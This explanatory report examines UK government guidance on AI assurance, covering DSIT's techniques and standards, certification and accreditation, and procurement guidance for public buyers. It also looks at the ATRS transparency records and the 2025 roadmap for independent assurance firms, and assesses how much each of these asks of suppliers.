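# UK government guidance on AI assurance and what it asks of public buyers

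## What AI assurance means, and the 2024 Introduction

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of an AI system or the organisation behind it. A council buying a chatbot for housing queries, or a hospital buying software to read scans, often sees little more than the seller chooses to show. Assurance gives these buyers evidence to check the seller's claims. The developer, the organisation using the system, or a body independent of both can do this work. When an independent body does it, it is called third-party assurance. In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) writes the general guidance on AI assurance, while other parts of government tell public bodies how to buy AI.

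According to DSIT's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), the term "assurance" began in accountancy and later spread to cyber security and quality management. It entered AI policy through the government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which set five principles for AI in every sector. Systems should be safe and secure, be as open and explainable as their use calls for, and treat people fairly. It should be clear who is accountable for them, and people should be able to challenge harmful decisions. The white paper left existing regulators to apply the principles in their own fields. DSIT presents the principles as the "what" of AI governance, and assurance and technical standards as the "how".

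Several organisations share the work of AI assurance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish global standards, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) represents the UK in writing them. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) checks the bodies that test and certify. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, researches assurance methods and runs the AI Standards Hub with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory. In 2024 DSIT could find no chartered professional body focused on AI assurance. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that a consortium under BCS, the chartered institute for IT, began to address this gap in June 2026.

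### Three steps and six techniques

DSIT breaks assurance into three steps. Measuring means gathering quantitative or qualitative data on how a system performs and what effects it may have in different settings, along with documents on its design and management. Evaluating means judging the risks and impacts, for instance against benchmarks in standards or regulators' guidelines. Communicating means sharing the findings in an internal report, a dashboard or a public statement, and in the longer term perhaps a certificate. Even if a supplier does the first two steps well, they don't help a buyer who never sees the results.

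The guide then lists six techniques, each with a short illustration.

| Technique | What the assessor does | DSIT's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Identifies what might go wrong, including bias, loss of privacy, misuse and damage to reputation | An online education platform holds staff workshops, sends out questionnaires and has its internal auditors quantify the risks |
| Impact assessment | Anticipates wider effects on equality, human rights, data protection or the environment | A waste company adapts a public toolkit before it deploys a sorting system, then publishes the results |
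| Bias audit | Examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias | An outside auditor tests a recruitment tool |
| Compliance audit | Reviews adherence to internal policies, regulations and the law | A manufacturer prepares to sell a new product abroad |
| Conformity assessment | Shows whether a product or system meets specified requirements, often with performance tests | An accredited body certifies a technology company's products |
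| Formal verification | Establishes, often by mathematical proof, whether a system satisfies specific requirements | A bank has consultants check a mortgage model before use |

In the guidance, an audit is a check against stated criteria, such as a law, a company policy or a definition of fairness. Risk and impact assessments are forecasts and rely much more on judgement. DSIT's examples include no company names or figures, so they explain the techniques but don't show how well they work.

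DSIT considers no single technique sufficient. In its view, low-risk uses can rely on a smaller range of techniques, while high-risk uses need a more robust combination. This is sensible, but the guide has no scale for sorting uses into low and high risk and no list of combinations that would suffice for either, so buyers must work out most of this themselves. A council could easily see that a tool that flags children at risk needs more scrutiny than one that transcribes meetings, but it could not learn from the guide how much more.

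### Standards, and a worked example

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, which experts and interested parties settle by consensus in a body such as ISO. DSIT sorts the standards relevant to AI into five types:

- foundational standards, which fix the meaning of terms;
- interface and architecture standards, which let systems and data work together;
- measurement and test methods;
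- process, management and governance standards;
- product and performance requirements, which set thresholds.

DSIT says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Standards matter because two auditors who define bias differently can examine the same tool and reach opposite verdicts.

In a recruitment example from DSIT, an auditor finds that a model passes more candidates from a certain area. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a hiring tool sifts 200 applicants from each of two areas and passes 60 from the first and 36 from the second. The pass rates are 30% and 18%, so the second area's rate is 0.6 times the first's. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gap runs from roughly 4 to 20 points.

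The auditor has measured a real difference but has not yet shown that it is unfair. Suppose the job needs a driving licence and the tool passes only people who hold one. If 100 applicants from the first area and 60 from the second have a licence, the tool has passed 60% of the qualified applicants from each area. If 100 applicants from each area have a licence, it has passed 60% of the qualified applicants from the first and 36% from the second. The ratio is 0.6 in both cases, but only in the second is there evidence of a fault in how the tool ranks qualified people. Even in the first case, the licence requirement may be unfair, because the employer may not really need every recruit to drive. Area of residence is not a protected characteristic in equality law, but DSIT notes that it may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability, which are. DSIT also observes that most bias audits measure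 purely technical or statistical notions of fairness, so they may go no further than calculating the ratio.

Standards help with this by requiring the auditor to settle certain questions openly. DSIT lists four for a bias audit: what "bias" and "fairness" mean (equal pass rates for everyone, or for the qualified), what processes the organisation has to support fair innovation, which methods and metrics the auditor will use, and what result is acceptable for the tool to go into service. For the last question, DSIT refers to two ISO/IEC documents but gives no figure. One of them, TR 24027, is a technical report, a type of ISO document that provides information and sets no requirements. For a public service, the buyer still has to decide whether 0.6 is tolerable.

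The company in DSIT's case built and trained its own tool, so it could give the auditor access to its data and systems. A public body that buys a finished product can provide that access only if the supplier agrees.

### Certification and accreditation

Sellers often mention certification and accreditation together, but they are different checks. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* defines certification as an independent body's statement that a product, service, organisation or individual has met objective standards of quality or performance. Accreditation is confirmation by UKAS that the certifying or testing body is itself competent and impartial. The Department for Business and Trade's *Accreditation* page calls this "checking the checkers". UKAS is the sole national accreditation body under 2009 regulations.

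ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A certification body might, for example, examine a software firm's management system and issue a certificate, and UKAS assesses the certification body. The certificate covers the firm's processes, and it can be issued without anyone involved having tested whether the firm's hiring tool treats applicants from two areas alike.

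Certifiers can also work without accreditation, and the Department for Business and Trade reports concern in the industry about the growing number that do. A business that falsely suggests it is accredited may be committing an offence. A buyer who receives a certificate therefore needs to know what it covers and whether UKAS has accredited the issuer for that activity.

DSIT states the government's policy that organisations seeking third-party conformity assessment should obtain it from a UKAS-accredited body. The policy document itself, the Department for Business and Trade's *Conformity assessment and accreditation policy in the UK* (2023), is softer. In it, the department "recommends" that businesses, government and local authorities use UKAS-accredited services "where they exist", and says it has no general preference for third-party checks over others. The government makes a firmer commitment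 in a memorandum with UKAS, excerpted in UKAS's *UK accreditation post EU-exit*. It "will specify" a UKAS-accredited body where national legislation or guidance requires an assessment that accreditation covers. The Introduction itself requires no conformity assessment for AI, so its guidance to public buyers on this point is only a recommendation.

UKAS cannot accredit firms for "assurance as a service", the part of the market in which consultants help clients build good governance. Doing so would create a conflict of interest, because UKAS may also have to review those clients' services.

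### What the guide offers a buyer

DSIT states on its landing page that the Introduction is primarily for industry and regulators, though the government's AI Playbook also describes it for public bodies. DSIT names "organisations procuring AI systems" among the audiences for the work of regulators, standards bodies and accreditation bodies. The Introduction closes by advising organisations to consider existing regulation, train staff, review internal governance, watch for new guidance from regulators and take part in standards work. This advice does not cover what a buyer should ask a supplier.

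The nearest thing to purchasing advice is a small table that matches what an organisation wants to demonstrate with a way of demonstrating it. To show that it has "understood the potential risks of AI systems it is buying", DSIT suggests that an organisation use an algorithmic impact assessment. The table lists a UKAS-accredited conformity assessment body as the provider and "(self) assessment against proprietary framework or responsible AI toolkit" as the benchmark. The entry is the same in the PDF and on the web page, so it is not a result of web formatting.

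The combination is still strange, because an accredited outside body and a self-assessment are different kinds of evidence and DSIT does not explain how they fit together. A proprietary framework is also not a consensus standard, so by DSIT's own test the result is closer to advice than to assurance. Another entry in the table is more usable because Parliament has supplied the criteria. To show that systems it is "building or buying" comply with data protection rules, an organisation can commission a third-party compliance audit against the UK GDPR, the main data protection law.

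DSIT also says that all systems using personal data must have a data protection impact assessment. This goes further than Article 35 of the UK GDPR, which requires one only where processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. DSIT promised to update the guide regularly, but in July 2026 its landing page still listed only the original publication date, 12 February 2024.

### A method for AI that suppliers build

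Buyers can find case studies in the DSIT Portfolio, a searchable collection that the department opened with the trade body techUK in June 2023. It is for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or procures AI. GOV.UK's index page, *Document type*, lists 75 entries. Developers and assurance firms submit the cases, and DSIT warns that inclusion is not a government endorsement.

One entry, The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, deals directly with bought-in AI. A system is "third-party" here if an outside organisation does at least part of its design, development or deployment. For the research, Powell and Oswald (2024) interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives.

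Their method has two stages. First, the supplier and the customer together fill in a "system card", a structured document that gathers the evidence on one AI system. It has six parts: a summary; the purpose and legal basis; the supply chain; performance and security; ethics; and plans for monitoring and review. The customer writes the part on purpose and legal basis alone. From the supplier it wants, among other things:

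- the source of the training data, with links to the datasets and any audits of them where possible;
- the models, hardware and computing power behind the system, and how the parts fit together;
- performance results, broken down by group where relevant, with reasons for the choice of metric;
- reports from red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find weaknesses;
- evidence on fairness and privacy, such as impact assessments.

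Powell and Oswald insist on evidence because a description alone is easy to write. One government interviewee complained that people can "just write down an opinion" on a model card, the shorter document that developers commonly publish with a model. The customer will usually need to run its own performance tests too, because a supplier cannot fully reproduce the conditions in which the system will work.

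In the second stage, the customer's own staff review the card, and the reviewers should not be the people who filled it in. Interviewees wanted reviewers with technical, legal and ethical expertise, and one proposed a multidisciplinary board to inform a senior responsible officer. They also doubted that enough people have this expertise. Most did not see independent oversight bodies as integral to the process. Powell and Oswald acknowledge that this leaves a risk of "marking your own homework favourably". Their remedies include checks elsewhere in the public sector and secondments from industry.

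All of this depends on the supplier being willing to share information. Powell and Oswald therefore want contracts to allow audits and spot-checks, including by an independent third party, and to require suppliers to provide records of where data came from and to report and fix faults. Without such terms, a customer whose supplier won't share information must fill in what it can and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The Alan Turing Institute lists supplier reluctance as a limitation of the method, along with the expertise and staff time it requires.

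In 2024 the method was a proposal, and its inventors asked for trials. In *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) drew on 15 interviews to describe actual practice. National security organisations still did most assurance in-house. They used model cards, and the intelligence agency GCHQ created a system with a technical review followed by a policy review. These organisations had invested in their own staff early, when there were few outside providers. Police forces had fewer specialists and commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test live facial recognition, and the laboratory in turn hired a private company. Most public buyers are probably closer to the police than to GCHQ in specialist staff, so a method that relies on in-house expert reviewers will be hardest for them to use.

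## What public buyers were told to ask of suppliers, 2020 to early 2025

Public buyers had advice on buying AI more than three years before DSIT published the Introduction. The Office for AI, a government policy unit, developed the *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) with partners including the World Economic Forum and the Crown Commercial Service (CCS), then the government's central purchasing body. The Guidelines are for central government departments, though other public bodies may follow them. They cover four stages of a purchase: planning, publishing the tender, choosing a supplier and managing the contract.

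### A purchase under the 2020 Guidelines

At the planning stage, the buyer should first have data architects and data scientists find out whether its data for the project exist, how complete they are and what bias they may contain. If no data will be available, the government sees no point in discussing an AI purchase. A buyer that can't do this work thoroughly can make a data check a requirement in its invitation to tender, the document it uses to seek bids from suppliers.

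The buyer should also begin an impact assessment before tendering. It covers the public benefit, the effects on people, data quality and bias, unintended consequences, and the system's lifetime cost. This first version will be incomplete, because the buyer doesn't yet know which system it will get. A department that wants a tool to sort benefit claims can work out early which claimants an error would hurt most, but it can't assess how often a product makes such errors until it has seen the bids. The government therefore wants buyers to review the assessment at key decision points, including some "go/no go" decisions, and after any substantial change to the design.

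Following this guidance takes specialists, who are scarce. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) cites a National Audit Office survey in which 70% of responding government bodies said that difficulty recruiting and retaining people with AI skills was a barrier to adopting AI.

In the tender, the buyer should describe the problem and let suppliers propose a solution. The government suggests asking how the supplier chooses variables, what type of machine learning it uses, what the model's limitations are and where the training data came from. Asking about variables could reveal, for instance, that a hiring tool rejects everyone without a driving licence. Buyers should also ask for an "explainable" approach, meaning that their own staff and other suppliers can interpret the system's results. They "can also consider the requirement for independent audits of the algorithms".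 This optional step is the nearest the Guidelines come to third-party assurance. The government warns that suppliers may not want to disclose how their systems work, but gives buyers little help with a supplier who refuses.

The Guidelines tell buyers evaluating bids to check whether suppliers have dealt with bias in the data and followed the right technical standards. Buyers can also ask suppliers to demonstrate good practice, such as an internal approach to AI ethics with examples of its use, tests of the model under a range of conditions, and a definition of acceptable performance. Nearly all of this concerns how the supplier works, and most of the evidence is likely to be the supplier's own account. A bidder could describe its testing without giving any results. Buyers that want error rates for different groups have to ask for them in the tender, and the Guidelines contain no pass marks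 or weightings for judging the answers.

The government advises buyers to keep testing the model once the contract is running, and to agree with the supplier how to monitor performance. It calls for "lifespan testing, not a one-time decision", because some faults only become evident in use. It also recommends logs that cover every phase from modelling to implementation, so that an auditor can later reconstruct what happened.

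The Guidelines give good advice on the whole, but a buyer who follows them could still choose a product that nobody except the supplier has tested, because the buyer examines its own data before the tender and tests the system after the award. An independent audit or a proof of concept (a small trial before the system goes live) would prevent this, but the Guidelines offer both only as options.

### AI in the bid and AI in the service

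The UK government's *PPN 02/24 Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2024) is a Procurement Policy Note, a type of instruction or advice to public buyers. It covers central government departments, their executive agencies and non-departmental public bodies, and other public buyers may adopt its approach. It includes three example questions that a buyer can add to a tender:

- whether the supplier used AI to help write any part of its bid;
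- a more open version of the same question, which asks for details of each use;
- whether the product or service on offer uses AI, and if so how.

In the questions about the bid, buyers also ask the supplier to confirm that it has checked any AI-assisted responses for accuracy. The government doesn't prohibit AI-written bids and likens them to bids written by a hired bid writer. But an AI-written bid may contain false statements, or be polished even though the firm can't do the work. Buyers can guard against these risks with clarification questions, site visits and supplier presentations, and they should allow time for more bids. They should also stop suppliers from training AI on confidential tender documents.

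None of these checks would show whether the AI in the service works. The question about the service matters most when the buyer doesn't think of the purchase as AI. In the government's example, a department buys a video-conferencing suite for its call quality and its compatibility with the department's existing software. The suite can also transcribe meetings, so the department has to settle whether the supplier may train its models on the transcripts.

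The three questions are optional, and buyers who use them should treat the answers as information only, not score them. Buyers may write and score other questions about AI if these are relevant to the contract and the tender documents explain the scoring. The example question on the service asks suppliers to describe the AI, but not to provide a test result, an audit or an impact assessment. Buyers who want that evidence to affect who wins the contract must write their own question.

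The UK government's *PPN 017* (2025) replaced the note on 24 February 2025 for procurements under the Procurement Act 2023. It updates the terminology and keeps the questions almost identical, and the government says it does not change policy.

### The AI Playbook's chapter on buying

Two weeks before PPN 017 took effect, the UK government (2025) published the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, its general guide to AI for public bodies. The chapter "Buying AI" lists 12 things to do when drafting requirements. Nine of them closely match headings in the 2020 Guidelines, from the problem statement to liability. The newer points are mostly practical, such as giving suppliers guidance on the budget and, where possible, dummy data. The list doesn't mention independent audits, although in another chapter the government recommends "transparency and auditing requirements for suppliers".

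The chapter lists the Introduction and the Portfolio under "legal and regulatory provisions" on AI, although neither is law, and doesn't mention them in its advice on requirements. The same list includes AI Management Essentials, a supplier self-assessment that DSIT was still developing. The government doesn't suggest that buyers turn the Introduction or the Portfolio into award criteria. Crown Commercial Service's *Buyer's Guidance* puts the Portfolio at the end, under "Other helpful information". The chapter's requirements list covers bias and data quality but doesn't mention bias audits or conformity assessments.

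Both guides refer buyers to a data ethics checklist for suppliers and claim that it "will mitigate bias". The checklist may prompt a supplier to look for bias, but the buyer would still need test results to know whether any remained.

The Playbook is much firmer on accountability, stating that responsibility for any decision an AI system makes or supports "always rests with the public organisation". A department therefore can't pass that responsibility to its supplier, so it has good reason to ask for evidence even where no rule requires it.

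### What a place on the AI purchasing list shows

Buyers can find AI suppliers through RM6200, a dynamic purchasing system that CCS opened in September 2020. This is a list of suppliers that new firms can apply to join at any time, whereas a framework agreement normally closes to new suppliers once it starts. According to the Government Commercial Agency's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page, the buyer filters the list by its needs, invites the matching suppliers to compete against a detailed specification, and evaluates their bids. The filtered list is valid for only two working days, because new firms may join and a buyer that leaves out an eligible supplier could breach procurement rules.

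The Playbook says Crown Commercial Service (CCS) carries out "basic compliance checks" on suppliers in a dynamic purchasing system and leaves the buyer to complete them. On most frameworks, CCS's checks are thorough and continuous. CCS's *Extension of existing Dynamic Purchasing System for Artificial Intelligence DPS* (2025) gives some of the entry conditions for RM6200. Suppliers must meet the selection criteria and the technical requirements of Cyber Essentials, a government scheme for basic protection against common internet attacks. These are mainly checks on the company, so a supplier's place on the list doesn't show that anyone has assured its product. A buyer should specify and evaluate assurance evidence in its own competition.

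RM6200 was due to end on 23 February 2026. In November 2025, CCS extended it to 23 February 2029 to allow time to design a replacement, and raised its estimated value to £400 million. CCS became the Government Commercial Agency in April 2026, and existing contract documents stayed valid. Contracts can last up to four years and may continue after RM6200 ends, so some could run into 2033 on terms that date from 2020.

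In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Chris Ward named the system as CCS's main way of giving public bodies access to AI expertise. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) quotes DSIT's May 2026 figures of 598 suppliers, around 85% of them small or medium-sized. DSIT gave these figures in its response to the Public Accounts Committee, which had reported concerns that a few large technology companies dominate the AI market. The figures show that small firms can compete, but they don't show how much of the money those firms win.

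### Which expectations are binding

The documents mix legal duties with suggestions, often on the same page. The table sorts the main expectations as of early 2025 by how binding they were.

| Force | What the buyer is expected to do | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Comply with data protection law, the public sector equality duty and procurement legislation, including the Procurement Act 2023 | Public buyers generally |
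| Mandatory policy | Publish records of certain algorithmic tools; obtain approval for larger digital spending | Central government, with some arm's-length bodies exempt from publishing records |
| Comply or explain | Follow the *Digital, Data and Technology Playbook*, a general guide to buying technology, or give reasons for departing from it | Central departments and their arm's-length bodies |
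| Advice | Use the 2020 Guidelines, the example disclosure questions, the AI Playbook's list of requirements, the Introduction and the Portfolio | Mainly central government; other public bodies may use them |

Public bodies' general legal duties also apply to their work with AI. Data protection law can require an impact assessment where a system uses personal data. The equality duty requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics, and the Guidelines tell buyers to assess how the duty applies before they start. Procurement law governs how buyers run the competition. These duties may give a buyer good reason to commission a bias audit, but the guides don't present any of them as a general requirement for independent assurance of AI.

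The Playbook says it is mandatory to "assure" digital and technology spending above £100,000 for anything public-facing and above £1 million for anything else. Here, "assure" means that an organisation's assurance board reviews the spending. The board may well ask about risk, but approving a budget does not mean it has found the AI system trustworthy.

### Publishing records of algorithmic tools

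The other mandatory policy is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a format for public bodies to publish what an algorithmic tool does and how they use it. The government made it mandatory for departments in February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) extends the duty to arm's-length bodies (public organisations run at some distance from ministers) if they provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. The standard is only recommended for councils.

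A body must publish a record if a tool has a significant influence on decisions that affect the public, or interacts with the public directly. The rule applies to pilots as well as finished systems. Whether a tool is in scope depends on how the body uses it. Software that turns handwriting into text is probably out of scope in an archive, but in scope if it reads application forms, because it could misread some applicants' handwriting and affect their chances.

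The requirement to publish a record also covers tools bought from suppliers. The government says that suppliers who sell tools for decisions about the public should be comfortable with this openness, and that buyers should make the expectation clear in the tender. Buyers can withhold commercially sensitive details, but the government warns against using this exemption too broadly. The requirement gives buyers more leverage than the disclosure questions do, because a department that must publish has a reason to demand the information from its supplier. The department writes the record itself, and no independent body has to confirm it.

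The ATRS is not law, and the government enforces it mainly through budgets. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025) explains that officials check for ATRS compliance when they review digital spending above the thresholds that is flagged as AI. The DSIT minister Ian Murray said, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), that before teams receive funds they must commit to publishing a record. This is weaker than requiring them to have published one. The check could also miss cheap tools. For example, a department's £60,000 public chatbot would need a record but would fall below the £100,000 threshold.

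Compliance was poor at first. By January 2025 public bodies had published only 33 records, and the Public Accounts Committee warned that slow progress was jeopardising public trust. The total had passed 70 by May, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gave a total of 125 in April 2026.

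In November 2025 Murray gave the total number of records as "over 36", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), although another minister had told Parliament in July that it was over 70. The lower number probably comes from Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a May blog post that counted 26 new records from central government and 10 from devolved and local bodies. Those 36 were only the latest batch, and adding the 33 from January makes 69, which is close to the total reported in May.

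The Government Digital Service reports that departments met their target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool they had identified by that March. The target excluded arm's-length bodies and any tools that departments had missed or had adopted after March. Murray also said that government has no single mandatory system for counting all the AI tools it uses. The 125 records are therefore not enough to work out what share of the tools that need a record have one.

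### What councils could learn from the guidance

Councils are outside the ATRS mandate, and for them nearly everything short of law is advice. In *Buying AI* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, examined how useful that advice was. After talking to people involved in public procurement, it chose 16 pieces of guidance, legislation and policy relevant to local government purchases of AI in England. It analysed how they treat fairness, transparency, public engagement, public benefit and impact assessments.

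It concluded that councils had no "clear or comprehensive account of how to procure AI in the public interest". The 16 documents contained more than 50 terms for some kind of benefit to society, including 14 related to fairness and eight to transparency. The documents defined only some of these terms and sometimes used them interchangeably. This would make it hard for a council to write a scored question about fairness, because two bidders could interpret fairness differently and both claim to comply.

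The institute also found that government guidance did not always match legal duties, and that councils had little practical help with questioning suppliers, for example on how to request access to underlying data for testing. It recommended shorter and more consistent guidance, agreed definitions, and a pilot of a standard algorithmic impact assessment for councils to use when buying AI.

The study analysed documents, so it can't show how often councils bought unsuitable systems or whether clearer guidance would have prevented this. The institute planned further research with buyers and suppliers on the practical barriers. Its criticism of the guidance is nonetheless convincing, and the AI Playbook addressed only part of it five months later. The Playbook brought together much of the scattered advice, but its buying chapter has no model wording that a council could use to ask a supplier for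 test data.

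## The 2025 roadmap for independent assurance firms

A council that can't get or interpret a supplier's test data could hire an independent firm to examine the system. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out how the government hoped to increase the number of such firms and make them more reliable.

### How large the market is

DSIT counts 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market and values the market at £1.01 billion in 2024. The value is gross value added, roughly what firms' output is worth after subtracting the goods and services they buy in. Both numbers come from DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study from November of that year. The 524 firms fall into four groups:

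- 225 AI developers;
- 182 diversified firms, which sell assurance alongside other services;
- 84 specialised AI assurance companies;
- 33 in-house adopters, which use AI themselves.

Almost half of the firms are therefore developers or in-house adopters. Some developers may also assure other companies' systems, but DSIT doesn't say how many. The specialised companies contribute £0.36 billion, just over a third of the total value. In the roadmap, DSIT describes third-party firms as "a relatively small portion" of the market but gives no figure. A buyer who wants an independent assurer probably has far fewer than 524 firms to choose from.

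Elsewhere in the roadmap, DSIT says its November 2024 analysis identified "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms". The analysis's main report doesn't include that count, and no combination of the four groups adds up to 161. The number may come from a narrower definition, but DSIT doesn't give one. The total of 524 has better support, because its parts are public and add up.

DSIT's two forecasts for the AI assurance market in 2035 rest on different assumptions. The November 2024 study forecasts £6.53 billion if the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even with many of its current barriers in place. Frontier Economics, which did the economic analysis, states the same assumption in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*. The roadmap forecasts £18.8 billion if the barriers to widespread AI adoption are removed. Starting from £1.01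 billion, the market would have to grow by about 18% a year for 11 years to reach the lower forecast, and by about 30% a year to reach the higher one.

DSIT gives no method for the £18.8 billion, and ministers described the figure inconsistently. The roadmap's foreword says the market could reach "over" that sum. *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), DSIT's statement to Parliament on the same day, describes the sum as a ceiling, saying the market could be worth "as much as" that. The £6.53 billion forecast is easier to defend because its assumption is explicit, although five years of growth in a young market are a weak basis for predicting the next 11.

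### Four barriers

DSIT names four barriers that hold independent firms back: quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

The quality barrier is that customers can't tell good assurance from bad. Technical standards for AI are still developing, and in September 2025 no UKAS-accredited organisation issued certifications in AI assurance skills. DSIT also cites a finding by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that up to 38% of tools for governing AI may rely on potentially harmful metrics. DSIT had described this finding more carefully in the November 2024 study, where the share referred to the tools the Forum had assessed and included those that merely mention a problematic metric. The finding is good evidence that flawed tools exist, but not of how common they are in the UK market.

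An assurer may need to know machine learning, law, AI governance and the sector where a system will be used. DSIT and The Alan Turing Institute studied AI auditors and found that they must be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Assurance firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and often have little practical use.

The innovation barrier is that firms need testing methods that keep pace with AI, but they can see little of how developers build new systems and have little commercial reason to invest in research. DSIT had already spent over £500,000 on the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funded four teams to develop new bias audits and ended in March 2025.

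Access to information matters most to a public buyer because it limits what any audit can establish. A company may withhold information to protect trade secrets or because it fears that sharing too much will weaken its security. Some companies have never kept the necessary records.

### What an auditor can and can't establish

DSIT describes levels of access ranging from relevant documents alone to "white box" access, in which the auditor can study a system's inner workings. It doesn't say what an auditor could conclude at each level. The hiring tool that passes 30% of applicants from one area and 18% from another can illustrate how those conclusions differ.

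An auditor who sees only documents can check whether the developer chose a measure of fairness, who approved the tool for release, and whether the reported tests covered the right groups of applicants. The auditor can often spot gaps and contradictions too, but can't confirm that the tests produced the reported results, such as equal pass rates, or that the developer tested the version now on sale.

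An auditor who can also submit applications and see the results can measure the pass rates directly, without knowing how the tool works. This would reveal the 12-point gap but probably not its cause, and would reveal little about types of applicant the auditor didn't try.

Full access adds the training data, the algorithm and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), so the auditor can look for the cause. The tool may have learned from past hiring decisions that favoured one area, or it may reject everyone without a driving licence. Knowing the cause doesn't settle whether the tool is fair, and the auditor still can't be sure how recruiters will use the results or how the tool will treat next year's applicants. If the tool contains a large neural network, an auditor with every parameter may still be unable to explain a particular rejection. The auditor also still needs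 the documents, because the parameters don't show how the company handles complaints or approves updates.

Two services called "AI audits" can therefore provide very different evidence. In its November 2024 study, DSIT cites a finding by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators, that larger providers tended to audit a system's full lifecycle while smaller ones tended to offer "hands-off governance audits". A buyer comparing quotes should ask what access each auditor will have.

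DSIT suggests three ways to widen access. The first is a secure computing environment where auditors can test a system without exposing its contents, which the government's AI Security Institute has piloted with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The second is government-backed guidelines on what to share. The third is transparency standards. DSIT says that one of these, IEEE 7001, "requires" all government-funded AI systems to be suitably transparent. This is misleading, because IEEE standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them, so a public buyer who wants that transparency has to write it into the contract.

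### Three routes to quality

DSIT considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance: certifying the professionals who do it, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. Certifying AI products was out of scope, so the roadmap, if it succeeds, will help buyers choose an auditor but won't give them a quality mark for products such as chatbots.

DSIT chose to start with certifying or registering AI assurance professionals. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, had called for a register, and data scientists already had certifications to build on. The UK Cyber Security Council offered a model, with one standard of competence for the whole field and specialisms within it. Firms could use qualified staff to win business, and newcomers would have a clearer route into the profession. DSIT suggests beginning with AI auditing, which is more mature than the rest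 of the market. It also accepts that a regulated professional body would be premature, and that certification would depend on training that largely doesn't exist yet.

The case for certifying processes is that customers would know what a bias audit consists of, whoever performed it. International standards would also help UK firms sell abroad. DSIT's objections are cost, delay and rigidity. In cyber security, certification under the Common Criteria scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms decided against it because of the price. Assurance firms also tailor their work to each client, and a certificate could imply agreement on methods where there is none.

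DSIT points to ISO/IEC 24027 as a possible basis for certifying bias audits, and BSI uses it in its own algorithm testing service. But that technical report sets no requirements, so someone would have to write some before a certifier could check whether they were met.

Accreditation has a different advantage, because UKAS, an outside body, checks whether a firm is impartial as well as competent. A code of ethics can tell individual auditors to be impartial, but a well-qualified auditor may still work for a firm that depends on fees from the companies it audits. This matters for DSIT's argument because the 35 members of the public in its focus groups cared as much about who did the assurance as about how, and would not trust assurance by a profit-motivated developer alone.

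DSIT objects that assurance services vary too much for general requirements and that few suitable standards exist. Yet it also says that accredited certification of firms' management systems "may therefore be the most feasible way" to improve their quality in the near term. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that professionalisation has the greatest near-term potential.

Starting with people is still defensible, since experts can agree on a code and a list of skills before the technical standards are ready. The choice also suits BCS. BCS says in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* that its recommendations "feature throughout the Roadmap", and it now leads the work on the new profession. UKAS and BSI have a similar interest in accreditation and certification, and both have seats in the same group.

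### What DSIT promised and what exists

That group is the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which began work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* names Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, as chair and BCS's chief executive as vice-chair. The other founding members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. techUK leads an advisory group for industry. None of the founding members represents public buyers, though BCS also mentions unnamed observers.

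DSIT convened the consortium for an initial year and gave it three main products to work on: a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills assurers need, and a map of the information they must have access to. techUK's *One year on*, which announced a review event for 28 September 2026, described all three as still "underway". techUK planned to have practitioners test an "emerging" skills framework at the event, so some kind of draft probably existed. It also listed the lack of a professional body among the sector's unsolved problems. Professional certification or a register is further off, because DSIT wants the code and the skills framework to come first.

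DSIT promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026, but in January 2026 it awarded NPL a contract to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. The award notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), lists the contract's value as £10.5 million before VAT and its estimated dates as April 2026 to March 2030. DSIT held no competition, citing technical reasons and a lack of reasonable alternatives.

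In *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, Horton (2026) calls the Centre "a central pillar" of the Fund. The award notice doesn't mention the Fund, so it is unclear whether the £10.5 million award comes out of the Fund's £11 million. If it does, £500,000 is left for other organisations, unless NPL passes on some of its share. In September, months after the promised date, techUK's announcement still described the Fund as about to open for applications.

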